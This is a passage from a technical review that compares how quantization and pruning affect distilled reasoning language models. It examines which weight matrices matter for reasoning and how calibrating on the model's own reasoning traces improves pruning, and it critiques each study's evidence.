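| | 3-bit GPTQ | 46.7 | 71.8 | 99.3 | 72.6 |
| | 50% SparseGPT | 23.3 | 71.6 | 97.6 | 64.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Uncompressed | 64.4 | 82.3 | 99.9 | 82.2 |
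| | 3-bit GPTQ | 44.4 | 74.2 | 98.9 | 72.5 |
| | 50% SparseGPT | 25.6 | 75.1 | 97.9 | 66.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Uncompressed | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
| | 4-bit AWQ | 47.8 | 68.0 | 84.0 | 66.6 |
| | 3-bit GPTQ | 11.1 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 47.8 |
| | 50% AlphaPruning | 6.7 | 61.7 | 79.6 | 49.3 |

(AlphaPruning uses SparseGPT but removes more weights from some layers than from others.)

Pruning half the weights of the 70B model cut its AIME score by almost two-thirds and its FOLIO score by a tenth, but barely lowered its Temporal Sequences score. Nothing in SparseGPT's perplexity result for a large ordinary model at the same sparsity had suggested this.

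Models with half their weights pruned also use memory inefficiently. They average 9 bits per original weight when the remaining weights are kept at 16 bits. The 3-bit GPTQ version of the 70B model uses about a third as much memory and solves twice as many AIME problems.

To find the sparsity at which performance collapses, Zhang and colleagues pruned the 70B model in steps, with one run at each sparsity. Its AIME score was 63.3 at 30% sparsity, 56.7 at 40%, 26.7 at 50% and zero at 60%. At 60%, though, the model correctly answered 95.6% of the Temporal Sequences questions and 65.0% of the FOLIO questions. At 70%, its Temporal Sequences score fell to 15.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. This is because models pruned this heavily often repeat a sentence until they run out of tokens.

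### How the probe scores a matrix

Each transformer layer in these models contains seven large weight matrices. Four belong to attention. The query, key and value matrices determine what a token takes from earlier tokens, and the output projection mixes the result back into the token's vector. The other three form the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}} \left[ \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\, x) \right].$$

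The up projection expands the vector *x*, the gate projection controls how much of each component passes through, and the down projection compresses the result back to the size of *x*. Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. The 8B Llama model has 32 layers, so it has 224 of these matrices.

The probe looks for matrices connected with four behaviours, which come from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*:

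- backtracking, when the model abandons its approach and tries another
- uncertainty estimation, when it states how sure it is
- example testing, when it tries out a hypothesis on a case
- adding knowledge, when it brings in a fact from outside the problem

Venhoff and colleagues found that backtracking, uncertainty estimation and example testing take up a larger share of sentences in models distilled from R1 than in ordinary models. Adding knowledge takes up a smaller share, so it is hardly characteristic of reasoning models. Their list of behaviors does not include self-verification, and backtracking is an imperfect substitute because a model can check a step, find it correct and continue without backtracking.

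Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label every passage that showed one of the behaviours in 120 model outputs, 30 from each test. A human evaluator checked samples of these labels, and the average share judged correct ranged from 78% for uncertainty estimation to 90% for backtracking and example testing.

For each matrix, they then recorded the activations, meaning the vector that the matrix outputs at each token. The difference of means compares the average activation in passages that show a behaviour *c* with the average over all text:

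$$u^c = \frac{1}{|D_+|} \sum_{s \in D_+} \bar a^c(s) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{s \in D} \bar a(s).$$

Here *D* is the set of all outputs, and *D₊* is the set of outputs that contain the behaviour. The first average covers only the marked tokens and the five tokens before each marked passage, where the model may already be shifting towards the behaviour. The researchers rescaled *u* to the length of the matrix's mean activation to get *ũ*, which points in the direction the matrix's output tends to move when the model shows a behaviour such as backtracking.

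A direction that accompanies backtracking doesn't necessarily cause it. The direct way to check is activation patching, which changes a matrix's output during a run and measures how the model's predictions change. That would take a separate run for every matrix and passage. Attribution patching estimates the same effect from gradients, which a single backward pass supplies for all the matrices at once:

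$$I^c = \frac{1}{|D_+|} \left| \sum_{s \in D_+} (\tilde u^c)^\top \frac{\partial L(s)}{\partial a} \right|.$$

*L* is the loss on the marked passage, which is high when the model gives that passage a low probability. A high score *I* means that shifting the matrix's output in the backtracking direction should greatly change the probability of the backtracking passage. The estimate is reliable only for small shifts, and *ũ* is as long as a typical activation, so the true effect could be quite different.

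In an invented example, a matrix with two outputs has a mean activation of (3, 4) over all text and (3.6, 3.2) over backtracking passages. The difference is (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. Rescaling it to length 5, the length of the mean activation over all text, gives *ũ* = (3, −4). If the gradient is (0.02, −0.01) in one passage and (0.02, 0) in another, its dot products with *ũ* are 0.10 and 0.06, and the score is their average, 0.08. If the second product were −0.06 instead, the score would be 0.02, because opposite effects cancel.

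To compare a model before and after compression, Zhang and colleagues divided each score by the sum of all scores. Suppose the model has two other matrices, B and C, and that quantization affects only the first one, A:

| Matrix | Score before | Share before | Score after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 80% | 0.03 | 60% |
| B | 0.01 | 10% | 0.01 | 20% |
| C | 0.01 | 10% | 0.01 | 20% |

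The shares of B and C double even though their scores haven't changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore ignored increases and mapped only the matrices whose shares fell. But a fall can be equally misleading, because A's share would also shrink if B's score rose and A's stayed the same.

### The up projection in the last layer

In the distilled 8B Llama model, the last layer's up projection had the highest score. It also stood out in the 7B Qwen model and in a 4B model that another developer had distilled from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. It did not stand out in Llama-3.1-8B, the model from which the 8B distillation started. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation created most of the important weights.

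To test the scores, they quantized one matrix of the 8B Llama model at a time to 3 bits by simple rounding and left the rest of the model unchanged.

| Matrix rounded to 3 bits | Rank by score | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
| Last layer, up | Highest in the model | 20.0 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 48.9 |
| Last layer, gate | Second in the last layer | 33.3 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 54.2 |
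| Last layer, value | Lowest in the last layer | 43.3 | 68.0 | 79.6 | 63.6 |
| Next-to-last layer, up | Second among up projections | 33.3 | 70.0 | 64.4 | 55.9 |
| First layer, up | Lowest among up projections | 6.7 | 64.5 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Rounding the last layer's up projection, which contains 0.7% of the model's weights, lowered the average from 65.2 to 48.9. This is a loss of 16.3 points, or a quarter of the original average, though Zhang and colleagues report it as 16.3%. Within the last layer, the losses follow the order of the scores.

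The first layer's up projection is an exception, because the method underestimated its importance. It had the lowest score of the 32 up projections, but rounding it lowered performance by 14.7 points, nearly as much as rounding the top-ranked matrix, and left the model able to solve only two AIME problems.

Zhang and colleagues attributed the AIME result for the first layer to chance and ran three more comparisons on AIME. The 8B model scored 20.0 when they rounded the last layer's up projection to 4 bits and 43.3 when they rounded the first layer's instead. At 5 bits, the scores were 26.7 and 30.0, a difference of one problem. For the 7B Qwen model at 3 bits, they were 16.7 and 46.7. The last layer's up projection is clearly sensitive to this rounding in both models, but the evidence on the first layer's is mixed.

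Rounding only this matrix to 4 bits cut the AIME score from 42.2 to 20.0, but rounding nearly the whole model to 4 bits, including this matrix, gave 47.8 with AWQ and 42.2 with GPTQ. Storing the matrix in 4 bits is evidently harmless if the rounding is done carefully. The large losses in the single-matrix test probably reflect how much simple rounding distorts this matrix, perhaps because of outliers, as well as how much the model depends on it.

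Zhang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, quantizing the whole 8B model with 3-bit AWQ and then restoring the three MLP matrices of the last layer to 16 bits. These matrices hold 2.2% of the weights, according to their ICLR 2026 slides.

| Version of the 8B Llama model | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit AWQ | 10.0 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 46.0 |
| 3-bit AWQ, last MLP at 16 bits | 16.7 | 67.0 | 74.0 | 52.57 |

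The 6.57 rise in the average is again in points, although Zhang and colleagues call it a percentage. It is 14% of the original 46.0. Every score in both experiments corresponds to a whole number of questions, so each apparently comes from a single run. If so, the standard error of the gain is roughly 3.6 points, and a real improvement is likely but not certain. The protected model also uses more memory, about 3.3 bits per weight instead of 3. Zhang and colleagues did not restore the MLP of a different layer for comparison, so the gain may not be specific to the last layer.

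Zhang and colleagues' third finding is that 4-bit AWQ most reduced the relative importance of the last layer and the gate projections of layers 9 to 23 in the 8B model. They infer that AWQ compresses these matrices too much, and they saw a similar pattern with GPTQ and with AlphaPruning at 30% sparsity. But the 4-bit AWQ model averaged 66.6, slightly more than the uncompressed one, so a matrix can evidently lose relative importance without visibly harming the model's reasoning.

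### Reasoning or output in general

Damage to the last layer could spoil any text, not just reasoning, because that layer does the final processing before the output head picks a token. To show that a matrix matters for reasoning in particular, an experiment needs a control task that the same damage harms much less, such as predicting ordinary prose or answering short questions. Zhang and colleagues ran no such control. MuSiQue can't serve as one because the 8B model scored zero on exact answers even before compression.

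Some of the paper's own evidence suggests that rounding the last layer's up projection damages the model's writing in general, not just its reasoning. As support for the result on that matrix, the paper reports that rounding it produced much more gibberish than rounding the first layer's up projection. The scores for the ordinary Llama model suggest otherwise, since a matrix that mattered equally for all text should have stood out there too.

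Venhoff and colleagues applied the same two techniques to the output of whole layers instead of single matrices, and found the largest effects in a different part of the network, the middle layers. In the 8B Llama model they chose layer 12 of 32. Adding the backtracking vector to the activations there made the model backtrack more on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made the model backtrack less. This test is more specific than the rounding experiments because it shows control over backtracking itself, not only a fall in accuracy.

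The two results can both be right, because a middle layer may start the change of approach while the last layer is needed to put it into words, as it is for everything else the model writes. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time, using trivia questions as a control, and also found that mathematics depends most on a few layers before the last. These layers were the same before and after distillation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation created the important weights.

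### The case for the attention output projection

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, attribute reasoning mainly to another matrix, the output projection of the attention block. They first subtracted the weights of each original model from those of its R1 distillation. The output projections had changed more than any other type of matrix in all the distillations from 7B to 70B, and second most in the 1.5B model.

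A large change doesn't prove that a matrix is responsible for a new ability, so Shao and Wu transplanted parts of the distilled 1.5B model into its original, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, without further training:

| Model | AIME 2024 problems solved, out of 30 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2,421 |
| With the distilled output projections | 6 | 5,418 |
| With the distilled query, key and value matrices | 0 | 2,058 |
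| With the distilled MLPs | 0 | 15,532 |
| Distilled model | 7 | 11,892 |

Replacing only the output projections brought the model within one problem of the distilled one, while replacing the MLPs made it write nonsense. But four extra problems on one small test are weak evidence, and replacing the output projections in the 7B models made outputs longer but not noticeably more accurate. Shao and Wu suspect that the larger models' normalization weights no longer matched.

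For larger models, they instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, on 1,000 reasoning traces, updating only some of its weights in each run. They also trained the embedding matrix, the output head and the normalization weights in every run.

| Matrices trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| Embeddings and head only | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
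| Plus output projections | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| Plus all attention matrices | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
| All weights | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

Training the output projections along with the embeddings and head, about a tenth of the weights in total, matched full training on AIME and came close on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond it gave only a third of the gain from full training. Results for a 14B model were similar. This is good evidence that changing the output projections is enough to bring out much of the reasoning in a capable model. Changing other matrices may also be enough, since Shao and Wu never trained the MLPs alone.

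Shao and Wu also ran a kind of control that the rounding experiments lacked. In Qwen2.5-32B, they set one type of matrix to zero throughout layers 5 to 30 and looked at the model's conversation. The model still wrote sensible replies without the output projections, but it wrote nonsense without the up, gate or down projections. This fits the suspicion that MLP matrices are necessary for any fluent text, though it isn't direct evidence about the last layer, which they left intact.

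The control is weaker evidence that the output projection specializes in reasoning. Setting the projection to zero removes everything that attention contributes in those layers, so the result applies to the whole attention block. Zeroing the value matrices has nearly the same effect and also left the conversation sensible. Shao and Wu judged the replies from examples instead of scoring them on a benchmark, and they did not report how well the damaged model could still reason. They acknowledge that some of their evidence is qualitative and that their evidence covers few model families.

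Shao and Wu disagree with Zhang and colleagues partly because the two groups asked different questions. Shao and Wu asked which matrices training has to change to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, while Zhang and colleagues asked which matrices in the finished model are most sensitive to damage. A matrix could be vital to the finished model but need little change during training. Sensitivity to damage is what matters for compression, but none of the five matrices that Zhang and colleagues rounded individually was an output projection.

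### Later tests of single matrices

In *Reasoning-Aware Compression*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) came closest to replicating the original study, which Mitra also worked on. They rounded every matrix of the distilled 8B Llama and 7B Qwen models to 4 bits, one at a time, and measured accuracy on 30 problems from each of several tests. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the Llama model's score fell most when they rounded an up projection in layer 20 or attention matrices in layers 16, 26 and 28, counting from 0 to 31. Rounding any one of these lowered the score by four problems out of 30. On MATH-500, only three of the 224 matrices had any effect, each lowering the score by one problem. Matrices in the Llama model's last layer were among the most damaging to round only on ProofWriter, a test of formal deduction.

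This fails to confirm the special role of the last layer's up projection, but it is only weak evidence against it. The 4-bit format was gentler than simple 3-bit rounding, and testing 224 matrices on 30 problems each will produce some large drops by chance. Twagirayezu and Mitra also cut off each math answer at 2,048 tokens. Their uncompressed Llama model scored only 57.5 on MATH-500, against DeepSeek's 89.1, probably because it often reached the limit before finishing.

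The ProofWriter results show how unreliable such a search can be. Rounding one output projection in the Qwen model apparently lowered its score by 50 points on the 30 problems used for the search, but rounding all 196 matrices raised its score on the other half of the dataset from 69.58 to 77.08.

A useful ranking should also beat a random one, but Twagirayezu and Mitra's did not on GSM8K. When they kept the most sensitive 10% of the Llama model's matrices at 16 bits and the rest at 4, the model scored 68.75, compared with 73.33 for a random 10% and 74.58 for the least sensitive 10%. On MATH-500, keeping the most sensitive matrices at 16 bits gave the best score, but by less than three points.

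Keeping all the attention matrices at 16 bits gave better results on mathematics than keeping all the MLPs at 16 bits in three out of four comparisons, even though the MLPs hold about 80% of the weights. This slightly favours Shao and Wu's view, but none of the differences in accuracy from the uncompressed models was statistically significant.

*QuantLRM* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group that reported the last-layer result, tries a different way of choosing which weights to protect. It rounds the distilled 32B Qwen model to 3 bits but keeps 5% of the weights at 16 bits, choosing them by channel (a row or column of a matrix). The averages below cover 120 AIME problems, FOLIO, Temporal Sequences and GPQA-Diamond.

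| Channels kept at 16 bits | Average score |
|---|---|
| Largest activations on ordinary text | 68.45 |
| Largest activations on reasoning traces | 66.80 |
| Largest weight changes during fine-tuning | 63.58 |
| Medium weight changes | 65.08 |
| Largest and smallest weight changes | 70.28 |

Protecting the channels that fine-tuning had changed most gave the worst result. This is a reason not to infer importance directly from the size of a change, as the first step of Shao and Wu's argument does. The best rule also favoured channels with many weights that fine-tuning had not changed at all, and its score fell to 62.88 without that preference. The researchers suggest that weights that barely change may support general abilities that reasoning also depends on, such as handling language and following instructions.

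The complete method uses these signals to set AWQ's scaling factors. At 3 bits, it raised the 32B model's average from 70.55, the best result among the other methods, to 73.58. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model trained with reinforcement learning, the average rose from 56.68 to 63.23. The method uses neither the behaviour scores nor any special protection for the last layer.

Reasoning traces also did not help identify the channels worth protecting. Choosing channels by their activations on ordinary text worked slightly better in both the 32B model and the 8B Llama model. In the 8B model, with 30% of the weights protected, the average was 26.35 using ordinary text and 24.00 using reasoning traces. The gaps are small, but they suggest that, at least for this kind of quantization, largely the same channels matter most for reasoning and for ordinary text.

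## Pruning with the model's own reasoning as calibration data

Calibration data matters far more for pruning than for quantization, where ordinary text worked about as well as reasoning traces for choosing which channels to protect. Lucas and colleagues used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of the distilled 7B Qwen model several times, changing only the calibration text. The uncompressed model solved 93.6% of MATH-500. The pruned model solved 74.4% when calibrated on web text, 81.2% when calibrated on mathematics problems, and 90.0% when the calibration data also included the model's own traces for such problems.

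### Fitting the weights to the trace

SparseGPT preserves a layer's output only on its calibration inputs, but a reasoning model mostly processes text it has written itself. If the model reads a 100-token prompt and writes 5,000 tokens, calibrating on prompts alone protects its behaviour on about 2% of the tokens it will process.

Lucas and colleagues call their remedy Reasoning-Aware Compression (RAC). It has four steps:

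1. Collect problems without their solutions. Lucas and colleagues took mathematics problems from the public OpenR1-Math collection and programming problems from the contest site Codeforces.
2. Have the uncompressed model answer each problem, writing up to 8,192 tokens.
3. Record what every layer receives at each token of the problem and of the trace, and put both sets of inputs into one matrix *X*.
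4. Prune each layer with this *X*, using the same algorithm as before.

The error that pruning minimises is a sum over tokens,

$$\lVert (W - \hat W) X \rVert^2 = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{prompt}} \lVert (W - \hat W)\, x_t \rVert^2 + \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{trace}} \lVert (W - \hat W)\, x_t \rVert^2,$$

so the long traces dominate it, just as they later dominate the model's work. All three kinds of calibration used a million tokens, which rules out quantity as the reason for the difference.

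Lucas and colleagues also checked the explanation directly. They took two pruned 7B models, one calibrated on prompts and one with RAC, and fed them MATH-500 problems and the uncompressed model's traces. They then measured how much each pruned model's final-layer output differed from the original's. The model calibrated on prompts stayed slightly closer on the problem statements, but the RAC model stayed closer nearly throughout the traces. Because the uncompressed model wrote those traces, the test doesn't show how the pruned models behave after making a mistake of their own.

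### Accuracy with half the weights removed

These are the MATH-500 scores after pruning to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT, with standard errors of one to two points. A dash marks a missing or unreliable score.

| Model | Uncompressed | Web text | Prompts only | Prompts and own traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.2 | 35.6 | 49.6 | 66.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.6 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
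| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 94.1 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.2 | – | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86.6 | 50.8 | 65.4 | 71.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.4 | 81.8 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.6 | – | 47.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2 | 56.4 | – | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.2 | 83.0 | 93.2 | 96.2 |

(For Qwen3-8B with prompts only, Lucas and colleagues print the same accuracy and run time as for Qwen3-1.7B, probably a copying error.)

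Adding traces to the calibration data recovers half of what the smallest model, at 1.5B, loses when calibrated on prompts alone, leaving it 16.8 points below the original. It scores 77.4 at 40% sparsity and 82.2 at 30%, where the remaining loss is within the noise. Size isn't the only factor, because the 8B Llama model loses 15.2 points with its own traces, while the 7B Qwen model loses only 3.6.

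A better pruning algorithm can help as much as better data. ALPS solves the same layer-by-layer problem as SparseGPT, but more exactly. With Qwen3-1.7B's own traces as calibration data, switching from SparseGPT to ALPS raised the pruned model's score from 64.8 to 78.8.

Zhang and colleagues' poor results at 50% sparsity came from calibration on web text, so they probably overstate the unavoidable damage. But the 7B model's near-recovery on MATH-500 doesn't carry over to programming. On LiveCodeBench the uncompressed model scored 37.4. Pruned to 50%, it scored 9.9 with web text, 22.8 with programming problems and 28.3 with its own traces, so even the best version lost a quarter of its score. The 1.5B model fell from 16.1 to 9.3 with its own traces and to 0.4 with web text. (Lucas and colleagues describe the score as the share of problems that at least one of 16 attempts solves. Their uncompressed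 figures are so close to DeepSeek's single-attempt scores that it is more likely an average over 16 attempts.)

Pruning lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 63.3 to 3.3 with web text as calibration data, to 30.0 with prompts, and to 50.0 with the model's own reasoning traces. Scores on 30 problems are noisy, but Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B also did best with their own traces.

### Fewer weights, longer runs

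Lucas and colleagues timed the whole MATH-500 test for each model. The table gives minutes at 50% sparsity.

| Model | Uncompressed | Web text | Prompts only | Prompts and own traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 22.6 | 156.5 | 154.8 | 56.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 23.3 | 135.0 | 115.6 | 35.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.3 | 171.4 | 124.1 | 84.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.3 | – | 174.0 | 100.6 |

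After Lucas and colleagues pruned half the weights of the 7B model, it took almost six times as long as the original when calibrated on web text, and still 1.5 times as long when calibrated on its own reasoning traces. The 32B model scored the same whether calibrated on prompts or traces, but took 73 minutes longer with prompts, so accuracy scores can miss a large part of the damage from pruning.

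Zeros scattered through a model's weights typically make it run faster on NVIDIA chips only when more than 90% of the weights are zero, as Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *From LLMs to LRMs*. The pruned model therefore takes the same time per token but writes more tokens, partly because it often fails to stop.

In *OBC-Prune*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) found that the uncompressed 7B model averaged 2,939 tokens per answer on MATH-500, while the version pruned to 50% sparsity with web-text calibration averaged 7,803. Their test took 8.5 minutes for the first model and 43.7 for the second, so 2.7 times the tokens took 5.1 times as long. A test run lasts until its slowest answer finishes, and a few very long traces can leave most of the GPU idle near the end. Later tokens also take longer to generate, since each one attends to a longer context.

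A lower limit on length removes most of the delay. Lucas and colleagues compared the uncompressed 7B model with a RAC version at 40% sparsity under three limits:

| Token limit | Uncompressed: accuracy | Minutes | Pruned: accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 93.6 | 23.3 | 91.2 | 29.1 |
| 8,192 | 90.4 | 10.5 | 89.8 | 10.4 |
| 4,096 | 82.4 | 8.4 | 83.6 | 8.6 |

The two models are equally accurate under the limit mainly because it lowers the accuracy of the uncompressed model, which needs long traces to gain its last few points. Even under the limit, the pruned model is no faster.

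When Lucas and colleagues applied the 2:4 pattern to all the MLP layers of the 14B model, throughput rose by 22%, from 1,426 to 1,740 tokens a second, but the MATH-500 score fell from 94.1 to 89.6.

Longer traces can cancel the gain from removing whole units. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning*, Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026) deleted MLP neurons from the 7B model, using its own traces as calibration data. The smaller model had 17% fewer parameters and needed 13 to 18% less computation per token, depending on context length. But its average trace grew from 386 tokens to 799 on GSM8K, and from 12,781 to 16,497 on AIME 2024. Multiplying these figures gives about 70% more computation per GSM8K problem and 12% more per AIME problem. On MATH-500, traces grew by 15.5%, which roughly cancelled the reduction in computation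 per token.

### Which traces work best

RAC uses the model's traces without selecting among them. In *Selective Self-Generated Calibration for Pruning Large Reasoning Models*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) investigated which traces make the best calibration data. (Their full title also begins with *Think Before You Prune*, but the work is separate from that of Wang and colleagues.) They pruned the 7B Qwen model to 50% with SparseGPT and averaged results over four answers per question on five tests: GSM8K, MATH-500, 60 AIME problems, GPQA-Diamond and OlympiadBench.

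| Calibration data | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncompressed) | 43.8 | 40.8 | 65.2 |
| Web text | 21.7 | 26.6 | 50.9 |
| Human-written mathematics solutions | 31.3 | 24.4 | 55.9 |
| Own answers with the thinking removed | 31.3 | 25.6 | 55.7 |
| Own traces | 34.3 | 34.8 | 60.1 |
| Own traces, selected | 39.2 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| Selected traces from Qwen3-14B | 35.8 | 28.7 | 58.3 |

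Calibrating on the model's own answers without the thinking worked no better than calibrating on human solutions. The benefit therefore comes from the reasoning trace, including its false starts and checks, and not just from using text the model wrote.

The selection rule discards problems that the model solves in more than 75% of 16 attempts. For each remaining problem, it selects a correct trace of median length if it fits. The evidence for calibrating on hard problems is fairly good. Average scores rose from 58.3 with easy problems to 59.9 with medium and 61.8 with hard ones, with most of the gains on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. The hard problems also had longer traces, averaging 7,375 tokens against 2,005, which may explain part of the gain.

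The evidence for preferring moderate-length traces is weaker. On the three hardest tests, models calibrated on median-length traces averaged 42.2, compared with 41.3 for randomly chosen traces, 40.4 for the longest and 39.6 for the shortest. The median-length traces' lead comes entirely from AIME, which has 60 problems. The longest traces did best on GPQA-Diamond, and the random ones did best on OlympiadBench. Incorrect traces worked nearly as well as correct ones, averaging 40.6 against 41.3.

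It isn't clear how much it matters that the traces come from the model being pruned. Lucas and colleagues pruned the distilled 7B model to 50% sparsity, and it scored 87.6 on MATH-500 with traces from the distilled 14B model and 90.0 with its own. At 40% sparsity there was no real difference. The Qwen3-14B traces in the table did worse, especially on science. Both distilled models learned from the same R1 samples, so their traces probably resemble each other more than they resemble Qwen3-14B's. Results from Ding and colleagues also suggest that matching the model's training data is what matters. They fine-tuned an 8B Llama model on a public set of reasoning traces, then removed 20% of it with structured pruning. The model did best when they used those same traces for both calibration and later retraining. An ordinary instruction-following model also did best with its own training data, so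 the effect isn't specific to reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues went further and weighted individual steps. Their method, Outcome-Based Calibration (OBC), starts from 128 problems that the uncompressed model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't, and takes one correct and one incorrect trace for each. It then blocks later tokens from attending to one sentence at a time and measures how much the model's later predictions change. A softmax turns these changes into shares *e* that add up to 1 over the trace. A token in sentence *k* gets the weight

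$$w = 1 + 2e_k \;\text{ in a correct trace}, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - 0.5e_k) \;\text{ in an incorrect one}.$$

Pruning then proceeds as usual, except that errors on heavily weighted tokens count for more.

OBC gave the best or joint best accuracy in nearly all of Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons. When pruned with Wanda at 50% sparsity, the 7B model scored 30.0 on MATH-500 when calibrated on web text, 43.0 with RAC, 65.6 with Xiang and colleagues' selection and 71.6 with OBC. With ALPS, the scores in the same order were 76.0, 77.6, 85.2 and 85.8.

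The weighting probably contributes little. In a trace of 100 sentences the average share is 0.01, so the average weight in a correct trace is 1.02. For a sentence to get a weight of even 1.2, blocking it would have to disturb the average later prediction by about 2.4 nats more than blocking any other sentence, which is a very large amount. The ablations fit this. At 40% sparsity, the 1.5B model scored 77.4 with the full method and 75.0 with equal weights for all sentences in a trace, a difference of little more than one standard error. Most of OBC's advantage over RAC more likely comes from its choice of problems and traces, which resembles Xiang and colleagues' rule.

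A model's own traces contain unnecessary reasoning, so pruning calibrated on them also preserves the neurons that produce it. Jing and colleagues tried to correct this by comparing long and short correct solutions to the same problems and preferentially removing neurons that were more active in the long ones. Traces became 8% shorter on GSM8K and 3% shorter on MATH-500 at about the same accuracy, but no shorter on AIME.

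### Scoring heads and channels by gradients

Wang and colleagues took a different route with RESP, which uses gradients to choose whole attention heads and MLP channels to remove. The model first writes traces for 500 training problems. RESP then computes the loss over the generated tokens alone, ignoring the prompt, and scores each weight by

$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \left| \frac{\partial L_{\text{generated}}}{\partial w} \cdot w \right| \,\right].$$

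Setting a weight *w* to zero changes it by −*w*, so multiplying this change by the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight approximates the change in the loss. Summing the scores within each head or channel gives a ranking across the whole model, and pruning removes the lowest-ranked units first. Periodically, the partly pruned model generates new reasoning traces for the same problems, and these replace the old ones.

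Wang and colleagues tested RESP on Qwen3-8B with GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice test of word problems. RESP builds on GISP, an earlier gradient method that doesn't use the model's own traces.

| Sparsity | Method | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Uncompressed | 96.7 | 87.6 |
| 20% | Structured Wanda | 85.9 | 51.4 |
| | GISP | 90.5 | 73.0 |
| | RESP | 95.5 | 83.7 |
| 30% | Structured Wanda | 16.4 | 11.2 |
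| | GISP | 79.7 | 27.1 |
| | RESP | 91.4 | 81.5 |
| 40% | Structured Wanda | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| | GISP | 14.4 | 12.6 |
| | RESP without new traces | 65.1 | 16.8 |
| | RESP | 81.3 | 59.6 |

New traces from the pruned model made little difference up to 30% sparsity but were essential at 40%. At that point the model reasons differently from the original, so gradients on the original's traces are less useful for identifying which units it still needs. At 50% sparsity, RESP scored only about 10% on MathQA even with new traces. Both tests are fairly easy, and the calibration problems came from the same datasets as the test problems.

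### Do own traces help reconstruction methods?

Wang and colleagues report that switching to the model's own traces greatly improved gradient-based pruning but gave almost no benefit to methods that preserve each layer's output. They suggest that calibration data has little effect on such methods. But Lucas and colleagues found that traces raised the 7B model's score by 8.8 points when it was pruned with SparseGPT, which is one of these methods.

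Part of the disagreement comes from different baselines. Lucas and colleagues added traces to bare problems, whereas Wang and colleagues substituted traces for human-written solutions, which already contain worked steps. In Xiang and colleagues' tests of the 7B model with Wanda, switching from web text to human solutions raised the average by 9.5 points, and switching from those to the model's own traces added only 1.7 more. With SparseGPT, the gains were 5.0 and 4.2. On GSM8K, the test Wang and colleagues used, the model's own traces beat human solutions by less than a point with either method.

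SparseGPT may gain more because it also uses the calibration inputs to adjust the remaining weights. But Lucas and colleagues also pruned Qwen3-8B with Wanda, and at 50% unstructured sparsity it scored 81.4 on MATH-500 when calibrated on prompts and 87.8 when calibrated on its own traces. Neither Wanda nor the choice of model can therefore fully explain the missing benefit.

The benefit of better calibration data also depends on the type of sparsity. With structured pruning at 30 and 40%, Wanda damaged the model so badly that better calibration data could help little. Wang and colleagues also limited GSM8K answers to 2,048 tokens, so a correct answer that a pruned model would have reached after that limit counted as wrong.

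The choice of calibration data can still matter in structured pruning. *ReCal* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also applied structured Wanda to Qwen3-8B, removing about 25% of its parameters, all from the MLPs. The pruned model averaged 2.2% on three years of AIME when calibrated on prompts and 25.7% when calibrated on the model's own traces, compared with 61.4% for the original. The trace calibration also gave extra weight to tokens where a first round of pruning had changed the predictions most. The paper doesn't separate the effect of this weighting from that of the traces, but the result is hard to reconcile with structured pruning being generally insensitive to calibration data.

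Much of RESP's advantage over Wanda may also depend on which units the methods remove. Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, found that trimming only the attention of Qwen3-14B left it unable to solve any AIME 2025 problem. Removing the same number of parameters from the MLPs lowered its score from 72.2% to 62.2%. Their method, LayerTrim, leaves attention unchanged, uses no gradients and calibrates on 24 of the model's own AIME traces. When they removed the equivalent of nine of the model's 40 layers, the model averaged 65.1 over five tests with LayerTrim and 58.3 with RESP.

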